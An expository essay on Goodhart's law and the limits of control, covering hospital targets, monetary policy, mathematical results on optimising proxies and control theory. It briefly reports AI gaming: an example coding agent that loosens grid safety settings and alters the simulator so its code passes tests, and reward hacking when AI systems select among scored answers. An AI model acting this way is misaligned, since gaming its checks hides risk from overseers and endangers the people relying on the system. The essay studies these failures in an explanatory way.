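Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined how England's four-hour target affected emergency patients. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours, a figure later cut to 95%. Lengths of stay would normally form a smooth curve, but the English curve has a spike just before four hours. Gruber and colleagues used the rest of the curve to estimate what it would have looked like without the target, and compared patients' treatment and survival in the same way. The target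 shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital.

Bevan and Hood had listed the same spike at four hours among their signs of gaming. Staff can cause a spike by altering the times or by hurrying, and the times alone don't show which happened. Deaths are better evidence because they are hard to falsify and were not part of the target. Mortality fell, which should not have happened if staff had only altered the times.

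Shorter waits may not have caused the fall in deaths, since patients also got more treatment. Gruber and colleagues favour shorter waits as the cause, but this part of their evidence is not causal, according to a VoxEU column about the study. Other research makes their explanation plausible. In 2022 Simon Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission to a ward was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. But the study of the spike could not detect harm to people elsewhere, such as someone at home whose ambulance was stuck outside a hospital.

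The four-hour figure therefore probably became a less reliable record of waiting times while helping to shorten them. Strathern's maxim is about how well a measure measures, but a controller may care more about its effects. Bevan and Hood discuss the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A method of monitoring deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But they think that if Shipman had known about the monitoring, he would have avoided detection by keeping the number of deaths below the level that set off an alarm. The monitoring might still have saved lives if he could stay below that level only by killing fewer people.

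Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game. They proposed independent audits of the data, more in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors would check, much as drivers know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also recommends using several measures, or choosing the measure after the work is done. He warns that secrecy can make people distrust the system, and that they cannot pursue a goal they haven't been told.

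### From money to inflation

Money targets kept causing trouble after 1975. In 1980 the British government announced a target of 7–11% growth in a version of M3, but it grew much faster. One reason was that the authorities had just abolished the "corset", a penalty that Goodhart had devised in 1973 for banks that attracted too many interest-bearing deposits. Business that had moved elsewhere to avoid the penalty returned to the banks and raised the measured money supply. Yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983.

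New Zealand adopted a target for inflation itself around 1990, and Britain followed in 1992. In *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, the economist Scott Sumner describes Goodhart's law as a claim about intermediate targets, which central banks adopt because they seem to move with the real goal. A central bank that targets the goal directly does not depend on that relationship holding.

Inflation targeting moves the problem of failing measures from the target to the forecast. A central bank's decisions take effect with a delay, so it still needs other indicators to forecast inflation. CLU CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy* notes that inflation one or two years ahead has proved hard to forecast, and suggests that indicators lose their value once forecasters rely on them.

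For about fifteen years British inflation stayed close to the target, but it is uncertain how much the target contributed to this. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted inflation targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. After allowing for this difference, they found no clear benefit from the targets.

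During the inflation of 2021 to 2023, the rate peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 11.1% in Britain that October, against targets of 2%. In May 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 2.5% at the end of the year, but it was 5.4% in December. British inflation returned to 2% in May 2024, after the Bank had raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% and energy prices had fallen.

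This was a serious failure of control, but it does not fit Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. The price index kept measuring prices, so everyone could see that central banks had missed their targets. Much of the inflation came from energy prices and disrupted supply chains, which would have raised prices under any target.

Lucas's argument may explain part of the forecasting error. Forecasters had estimated their models largely on data from decades when inflation was low and people expected it to stay low. Under those conditions, a jump in energy prices faded quickly. Once people noticed high inflation, pay and prices responded more strongly, so the old estimates were a poor guide.

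Money growth later regained some of its value as a guide to inflation. One common measure of the American money supply grew by about a quarter in the year to February 2021. In a book published in 2020, Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan predicted that inflation would rise above 5%, perhaps to around 10%, once lockdowns ended. Inflation did rise by roughly that much, but later than they predicted. In 2023 economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported that money growth and inflation are closely linked when inflation is high and hardly at all when it is low. If so, money growth may have looked useless as a guide for thirty years partly because central banks had kept inflation low, just as the heating records look useless in an office with a good thermostat.

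### Pressure and restraint

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) try to explain all such cases with one theory, which they call proxy failure. A "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a peahen that chooses a mate by his plumage, or the system in the brain that ranks possible actions. Proxy failure doesn't require anyone to intend deception. For example, many addictive drugs interfere with dopamine, which the brain uses as a rough signal of how valuable something is, so the brain comes to overvalue the drug.

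John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when success on it has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that do not serve the goal equally well. Agents will then tend to find the easiest ways to raise it, whether through thinking, trial and error or natural selection. In colonial Hanoi, for example, a bounty on rat tails led some residents to breed rats.

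This pressure does not always make a measure fail, and "failure" in their sense can mean only that the proxy and the goal partly diverge. A proxy may remain reliable if it directly causes the goal or if nobody can fake it. If all students' grades rise equally, the grades still show who did best. The regulator may also be under pressure. A company that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, while a ministry can keep making the same mistake for years. People's motives matter too. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) reports a simulation in which agents who care about the shared goal can keep competition from driving everyone to pursue only the proxy. But competition can still trap them in practices that serve the goal less well than they would like.

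The theory fits the English targets reasonably well. Managers were under strong pressure because their jobs depended on the figures. Shorter waits in emergency departments probably helped patients directly, which limited the damage. The eye clinic could easily see more new patients by cancelling follow-up appointments, and nothing in the ratings discouraged this.

However, the theory can explain almost any result, because people can attribute a proxy's failure to too much pressure and its success to something that restrained the pressure. Perrow's theory of accidents has a similar weakness when people judge how tightly coupled a system was only after seeing whether it failed. John and colleagues accept that nobody has yet rigorously tested their claim that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure the stakes and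 loopholes before a target takes effect, and predict where the proxy will drift from the goal.

The four health services of the United Kingdom allow a comparison, because they had similar hospitals but only England had star ratings. Reported waiting times improved most in England, where the stakes for managers were highest. Without systematic audits, nobody can say how much more gaming there was in England.

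## When does optimising a proxy harm the goal?

A controller cannot use Strathern's maxim to decide when to stop pursuing a measure that does some good, as the four-hour target in English hospitals probably did. Mathematicians and AI researchers have tried to work out when more optimisation pressure, meaning stronger selection for a high score, starts to do harm.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

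- Regressional: anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Students with the top marks in one exam usually do slightly worse in the next.
- Extremal: the usual relationship between proxy and goal may not hold at extreme values. An instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in a hurricane, and anyone who estimates the damage from its readings will then guess too low.
- Causal: the controller's own action breaks the link. A company that builds many windmills in a windy valley may slow the wind.
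- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. In colonial India, the story goes, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. On its own it is fairly harmless, because the top scorer is usually still better than someone picked at random. Most of the later mathematics deals with selection from a fixed set of candidates, so it covers luck and extreme values better than cases where changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal or where people game the measure.

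### Two hiring tests

Suppose a company gives job applicants a test. Let G be an applicant's ability at the job, M the test score and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the error, so that

M = G + ξ.

In the simplest case, ability and error follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ability and error then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is ability:

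E[G | M = m] = m/2.

An applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected ability of 3. These scores overstate ability, but a higher score always means higher expected ability. The correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 among all applicants to 0.27 among those who score above 4. Strathern's maxim is therefore true of this test, but the company should still hire the top scorer.

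Now take a test that is perfect except for a scanning fault that adds 10 points to one paper in 1,000. In other words, ξ is 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. The correlation between score and ability is 0.95, so this test looks much better than the other one. The company again hires the top scorer:

| Applicants | Expected score of the person hired | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
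| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

With 100 applicants, there is a 90% chance that no paper has the fault, in which case the company hires the most able applicant, whose ability averages 2.5. With 1,000 applicants, the chance that no paper has the fault drops to 37%. If any paper has it, the job goes to someone with a faulty paper, whose expected ability is zero if there is only one such paper. Going from 100 to 1,000 applicants therefore lowers the expected ability of the person hired, which is the goal, while the proxy keeps rising.

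The winner's ability rises again in the last rows because about 100 of the 100,000 applicants have faulty papers. They all get the same bonus, so the most able of them wins. This would not happen if faults came in all sizes, because a larger pool of applicants would include larger faults.

The company could avoid the problem by ignoring scores above 5, which fewer than one applicant in three million would reach honestly. But a cap works badly when the goal itself takes extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a program that trades shares. If its designers cap the reward, the program has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

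### Light and heavy tails

Whether selecting by a proxy does harm often depends on how common extreme errors are. Extreme values are rarer in a light-tailed distribution such as adult height, where nobody is three times as tall as the average person, than in a heavy-tailed one such as wealth, where some people have many thousands of times the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) mostly analyses errors that are independent of the goal. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the probability density of the error falls as x^(−4), which gives it a heavy tail. Errors above 10 then average 15, compared with only 10.1 if the errors follow a standard bell curve.

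Suppose the company considers only applicants who score above 10. Applicants with a goal value of 0 need an error above 10 to qualify, and those who qualify score 15 on average. Applicants with a goal value of 1 need an error above only 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, so those who qualify score 14.5 on average. Among all who qualify, the worse applicants therefore tend to have higher scores. As the company raises the cutoff further, the expected goal value of those who qualify falls back towards 0.5, the average for all applicants.

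Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result. If the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for extreme proxy values does no better than picking at random. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, selection can raise the expected goal without limit. A heavy tail in the goal can be useful. For example, a crude estimate of wealth is enough to find the one billionaire in a village.

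*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses some of the same terms as El-Mhamdi and Hoang with different meanings:

| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | The correlation disappears, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Further selection is useless | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Further selection does harm | The goal falls to its minimum |

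The bell-curve test is benign under the 2025 definitions. A goal that rises and then falls back to the average counts as strong Goodhart under the earlier definition, but only as weak Goodhart under the later one. The meaning of a claim that "strong Goodhart" is likely therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, trouble may begin once the selected share falls below

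√(1/ρ² − 1).

For a correlation of 0.99 the formula gives 14%, and picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the formula does not always hold. In one example where both goal and error had heavy tails, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, although the formula gave one in 256.

### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

Assuming that a proxy's error is independent of the true value is convenient but often wrong. For example, companies with poor results have the most reason to inflate their accounts. Kwa and colleagues think real AI reward models also violate this assumption, although the scores of the two they examined appeared to have light tails.

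Without independence, even bell-curve errors can do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses AI systems that produce many answers to a problem, score them and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half the answers are correct, and that scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong answers. Then 62% of answers scoring above 1 are correct, but only 50% of those above 2 and 6% of those above 4. Correct answers score better on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, so wrong answers make up most of the highest scores.

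*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns for this kind of selection. As selection gets stronger, the goal may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The hiring test with the scanning fault follows none of these, because ability rises, falls and rises again.

In its summary of results, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* labels light-tailed goals and errors benign even without independence. But its proof covers only the case where goal and error jointly follow a bell curve. There the expected goal changes by

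(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for each extra point of proxy, where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between goal and proxy. Selection therefore helps whenever the two were positively correlated to begin with, and anyone can check that in ordinary data. The example of correct and wrong answers does not have this reassuring property.

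With heavy-tailed errors, dependence between the error and the goal can push the goal to its minimum. In an example from the same paper, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Among candidates who score above 100, the expected goal is about 0.0001 in one version and about 0.000001 in another, where the error has a lighter tail. The lighter tail makes large errors rarer, but it also means that the candidates who have them have even lower goal values.

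El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm to the goal. In their worst case, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking for bias and spread would reveal no problem. The errors differ only in that extreme ones are more common where the goal is very low, so strong selection on the proxy leads to those cases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change the user's tastes. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this influence. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but the simulation shows how an algorithm that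 changes its users can produce errors that a test on old data would miss.

### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, by leaving out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four, but because space and attention are limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each is 5.

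Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than community well-being, so the designers set the system to maximise only those two. If no feature can fall below zero, the system reaches about 7.1 for each of them and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to improve its score. The proof requires every feature to use resources that another could use. This is often true, but some desirable features support each other. A hospital that prevents infections also shortens its patients' stays, so a target for shorter stays could encourage it to keep its wards clean.

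Omitted features can also reach their minimum without causing a disaster. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does a given amount of harm, however large, if two conditions hold. One is compactness, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The other is that some omitted feature can fall low enough to allow that much harm.

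Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, tests compactness on a world with only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best attainable world has about 3.3 each of happiness and beauty. A system that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. The total has fallen from 6 if the world began with 3 of each, but risen from 4 if it began with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why people end up worse off in one and better off in the other. Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can do harm with such goals too.

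Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they started. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, implies only that they do not get the best attainable result.

Actual Balance is easier to judge than compactness, because we only need to ask what life would be like without the omitted feature. The condition almost certainly holds for a city plan that leaves out drinking water and probably doesn't hold for one that leaves out ornamental fountains. Neth's own example is a university department that rewards only the number of papers its members publish. If the papers had no significance, no number of them would make up for that.

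These results describe what happens when a proxy is optimised to its limit. They don't show how soon the harm begins, and few real controllers optimise that far. The English eye clinic that cancelled follow-up appointments to see new patients made this kind of trade-off, but it did not stop treating existing patients altogether. Neth points out that a lack of control may prevent the harm, though relying on that would be unwise.

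In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation is safe if the system leaves the features that the proxy omits unchanged. It also helps if people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the system does not waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Neth objects that people would then have to be able to measure everything they care about, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

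Neth's alternative is to stop optimising a proxy when things get worse and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether the goal is improving, but delays and unrelated events can make that hard to judge. For example, the Saxon foresters would have had no reason to stop planting spruce during the first crop, which was successful.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe for an extremely capable AI system to pursue. In their analysis, the designer fixes the objective in advance, and it ranks outcomes regardless of the actions that lead to them. The system then learns how the world works and pursues the highest-ranked outcome it can achieve.

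In Marklund and colleagues' model, incompetence is safe because a robot that moves at random falls over and does little good or harm. A highly capable robot with a random objective might change the world beyond recognition. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two levels of performance.

In one example, a coding agent has to reduce outages on a power grid and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the settings that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

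They prove that a safe objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here v is the safety threshold, u is roughly how well the system would do with an arbitrary objective, and p is an upper bound on the average chance that the system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The term in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to provide for many alternatives.

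If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the term in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, specifying the objective takes about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. People could not practically supply that much by choosing between pairs of options, since each choice gives at most one bit, but a system might be able to learn what people want from libraries of text. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure, millions or billions of terabytes, because they assume that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes.

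The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Under this assumption, a system that learned that people dislike one flood could not infer that they would dislike the next. The theorem's result depends heavily on this assumption, which is the least plausible one because human preferences have patterns.

Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that the requirement stays huge, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But a system that cannot cause a particular flood may still be able to cause another. If the same is true of most groups, p is much larger and the requirement much smaller.

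A fixed objective is a more realistic assumption for some systems than others. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption, so that the system keeps learning what people want while it works.

They also prove a converse, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little the designer specifies, some proxy does better than the random baseline when combined with the right size of penalty for departing from the baseline behaviour. The main condition, that some of the baseline options may turn out better than others, is easy to accept. But the theorem gives no method for finding the proxy or the size of the penalty, and the gain may be tiny.

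A penalty of this kind can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have heavy tails, a system can stay as close as one likes to its usual behaviour and still score very highly without advancing the goal. Suppose it behaves normally except once in 100,000 times, when it exploits an error worth a million points. Its average score rises by 10, although its behaviour has barely changed. Goldilocks' Law avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of outcomes and a suitable proxy.

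### Is harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that harm to the goal is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Developers cannot write their true goal as a formula, so they cannot know how heavy the error's tail is. Harm is avoidable only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. The paper considers a thinner tail unlikely, because the proxy leaves many features unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to harm the goal, so the paper recommends limiting optimisation.

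The paper acknowledges that its theorems on tails cover only particular distributions. It also concludes too quickly that the tail is probably bad because nobody knows its shape. That ignorance is a reason for caution, but it does not make harm likely. A heavy tail alone also does not leave people worse off than they were at the start. If the error is independent of the goal, extreme selection on the proxy only returns the expected value of the goal to the average. It falls below the average only if the worst candidates have the largest errors or the proxy leaves out something essential.

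The case for a limit on control is stronger if it rests on features the proxy omits, because people can see that a proxy leaves out something they value without knowing a probability distribution. Anyone making this case must still show that the system is capable enough to sacrifice what was left out, and that nobody would intervene in time.

A controller may not need to know in advance when optimising a proxy will start to harm the goal. The company with the faulty scanner could discover the problem by comparing its recruits' scores with their work, if it could tolerate a few bad recruits. Setting a limit beforehand makes most sense when the first failure could be irreversible or go unnoticed for years.

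Such a limit also leads to a worse result if the error turns out to be harmless. With the bell-curve test, a company that stops at 100 applicants hires someone with an expected ability of 1.8. If it had considered 10,000, the expected ability would have been 2.7.

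## What do theorems about control rule out?

The results on proxies assume that a controller can move a system to whatever state scores best on the proxy. Control theorists study what that requires. At most, their theorems show that nobody can guarantee every outcome, and this applies to a system like an economy or a power grid only if it meets the theorems' conditions.

### Requisite variety

According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Take an office heater with two settings. Low makes the office 10 degrees warmer than the air outside, and high makes it 15 degrees warmer:

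| Outside | Office on low | Office on high |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 10°C | 15°C |
| 5°C | 15°C | 20°C |
| 10°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| 15°C | 25°C | 30°C |

A manager who checks the weather and then picks a setting cannot keep the office at one temperature. No temperature appears twice in the same column, so each setting produces a given temperature in at most one kind of weather. Two settings can therefore produce it in at most two of the four kinds of weather, so there must be at least two office temperatures. The manager can limit the office to two, 15°C and 25°C, by using high when it is 0°C or 10°C outside and low when it is 5°C or 15°C. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, provided that no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

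The law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of how good they are. If the manager wants 20°C, the plan that leaves only two temperatures never achieves it. Using high when it is 0°C or 5°C outside and low when it is 10°C or 15°C leaves three temperatures, but the office is at 20°C in two of the four kinds of weather. If any temperature from 15°C to 25°C is acceptable, two settings are enough in all four.

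Some systems also absorb disturbances without any response from the controller, as thick walls even out the weather. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a term for this buffering. It also points out that the popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, is not true in general. For example, a bacterium can only vary how often it moves randomly, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. A manager who treated it that way might buy a heater with more settings when the office needed insulation.

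The law is still evidence against full control, because the world can produce more kinds of disturbance than anyone has responses for. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on the variety of responses a system uses in practice, so a powerful heater may be too weak if someone has set it never to run at full power. But a controller needs separate responses only for disturbances that would otherwise lead to outcomes whose differences matter for its goal.

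### Does a controller need a model?

The manager in this example has to know the weather. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued for a much stronger requirement in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If they were right, nobody could control an economy well without something like a copy of it. They hoped their theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis.

They measured a regulator's success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their proof starts with a regulator that makes the entropy as low as possible. If, in some state of the system, it chose at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy further by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often. That is impossible, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome,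 and it may as well use only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way.

This is all that Conant and Ashby meant by a "model". John Wentworth, in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that hardly anyone else uses the word this way, since a regulator that copied its input to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Conant and Ashby admitted that some of the best regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complicated. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

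Wentworth then works out when a regulator does need a model in the ordinary sense. It must receive information before its task is set, there must be a reason to limit how much it stores, and the possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what it has learned could matter. To make the best decisions, it then has to store exactly what its information implies about the probable state of the system. A taxi driver is in roughly this position and must learn the city before knowing where the next passenger wants to go, whereas a bus driver with one route needs only a list of turns.

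In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator in their deterministic setting. Whenever a regulator keeps a system within acceptable bounds, an observer can interpret the regulator's internal states as consistently updated beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the regulator.

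The internal model principle, an engineering result from the 1970s, is more demanding. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. That copy can be very simple. For example, a controller that keeps adding up its past errors will eventually cancel a constant draught. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. This is sensible advice for anyone with varied and changing goals, but Conant and Ashby's theorem does not establish it.

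### How much must a controller observe?

The data-rate theorem puts a number on the information that control requires. In its simplest form it concerns a system that follows the rule

x' = ax + u,

where x is the system's distance from its target, x' is the distance one step later, and u is the controller's push. If a is greater than 1, any error grows unless the controller acts.

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a range of width L. One step later the range is aL wide. A push moves the range, but only an observation can narrow it, and an observation that distinguishes M cases narrows it to aL/M at best. Real systems also have small shocks, which widen the range a little at every step. To keep the range bounded, M must therefore be greater than a, so the controller needs more than log₂a bits per step.

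When a is 4, the controller needs more than two bits. Two bits distinguish four cases, which is just enough to offset the growth, so the shocks keep widening the range forever. With five cases, or about 2.3 bits, and shocks of at most 1 in either direction, the range settles at a width of 10, because 4 × 10/5 + 2 = 10.

One bit is enough if a is less than 2. Suppose a is 1.5, the shocks are the same, and the controller learns only whether x is positive or negative. If x starts between −4 and 4, the controller can keep it there forever by pushing it 3 units towards zero at every step.

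Shocks that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so sooner or later one will push x far outside the expected range. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) designed a controller that regularly checks whether x has escaped and, if so, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds x. They proved that five cases are still enough when a is 4, and that in general the smallest whole number above a is enough. The controller keeps the average size of the error bounded, but cannot guarantee that the error is small at any particular moment.

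In a system with many variables, only the patterns of movement that would grow without control add to the minimum information the controller needs. If two patterns double at every step and a thousand others die away, the controller needs little more than two bits per step. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same minimum applies when the sensors, rather than the connection to the controller, limit the information, though some kinds of sensor may have to supply more.

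Stabilising a system therefore takes far less knowledge than predicting it in full. Forecasting x a hundred steps ahead when a is 4 requires measuring the starting point to about 60 more decimal places than the accuracy wanted at the end, and knowing every shock in advance. A controller needs only a rough observation at each step. Over the hundred steps it receives about as many bits as the forecaster would need for the starting point, but they arrive gradually, and information about shocks arrives after they happen. The controller's advantage is that it doesn't need this information in advance, since Li and colleagues find that merely tracking the system's current state requires the same minimum rate of information as stabilising it.

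Some unpredictable systems need even less information to control. *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy* (2012) describes the general condition for keeping a nonlinear system within set limits. Roughly, the controller must receive information faster than the system generates it. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, shows that instability need not add to the information required if it never takes the system outside those limits. For example, a chaotic animal population that follows the rule x' = 4x(1 − x) stays between 0 and 1 by itself, so keeping it there takes no information.

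The theorem favors the controller by assuming that it knows a and can push as hard as it likes. In an economy, a may change with the policy, as Lucas warned. And if a is 1.5 but the strongest possible push is only 3, then once x passes 6 it grows by more than 3 at each step before the push is applied, so the controller can't bring it back however much information it has.

### Bode's integral

Keeping errors bounded is a modest aim. A controller usually wants to make them small, and here the engineer Hendrik Bode found a limit in the 1940s while working on amplifiers for telephone lines. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a control loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A factor below 1 means that the loop suppresses the disturbance. For a system that is stable without control, and a loop that responds weakly enough at very high frequencies,

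∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances, so it must be positive somewhere else, where the loop makes them worse.

An office manager who sets the heating once a day runs into the same limit. Each morning the manager corrects the heating by however much the office was too cold or too warm the day before. During a long cold spell this works well after the first day. But if cold and mild days alternate, the heating is always set for the wrong weather, and the temperature swings twice as far as it would if the manager did nothing. A more cautious manager might correct only half of each error:

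| Length of weather cycle | Swings with full correction | Swings with half correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 7 days | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 4 days | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 2 days | 2.00 | 1.33 |

A value of 1 means the swings are as large as they would be with no correction. The cautious manager amplifies fast changes less but also suppresses slow ones less. In both columns, the logarithms of the values average exactly zero over all frequencies. In 1989, the engineer Gunter Stein compared this to digging, in which one can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot make it disappear.

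Feedback amplifies disturbances more, on average, when the system is unstable. If errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the average of log₂|S| over all frequencies is log₂a, the same quantity as in the data-rate theorem. When a is 4, the loop multiplies disturbances by a geometric mean of 4 across frequencies.

But amplification does no harm at frequencies where there is nothing to amplify, so a manager in a place where the weather changes slowly should correct the full error. Bode's result applies only to controllers that follow a fixed linear rule and react to errors after they occur. With a good weather forecast, the manager could adjust the heating in advance and avoid the trade-off. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow similarly generates heat when its skin feels cold air, before its blood has cooled. They consider this better than correcting errors, which always leaves some variation.

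In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle extended the idea of a trade-off beyond control loops. In one of their models, the owner of a forest puts firebreaks where sparks usually land. Most fires stay small and the forest yields a lot of timber, but a spark in an unexpected place can burn a large part of the forest. Carlson and Doyle argued that many engineered and biological systems are also robust to the shocks they are designed for and fragile to others. Spain's grid was fragile in this way when its voltage rose in 2025.

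This pattern is plausible, but Bode's integral does not prove it. Nothing in the forest model has to add up to zero. An owner who gives up some timber can add firebreaks that protect against sparks everywhere. Airlines also added safeguards and became safer overall.

### Steering chaos with small pushes

Chaos makes long forecasts impossible, but it can reduce the effort needed for control. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that very small, well-timed adjustments can turn chaotic movement into any of a large number of regular cycles. A chaotic system already contains these cycles but never stays on one, because the slightest error grows. The controller waits until the system happens to come close to the chosen cycle, then nudges it back at every step.

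The simplest cycle of the chaotic animal population is a steady size of 0.75, where it would stay forever if it landed there exactly. From 0.74, it would go to 0.770 in one step, doubling the error. If a gamekeeper reduces the 4 in the rule to 3.893 for that step, the population goes to 0.749 instead, and the next correction can be about ten times smaller. This method never reduces the animals' fertility by more than 3%, whereas ending the swings permanently by cutting the 4 to 2.8 would require a 30% reduction.

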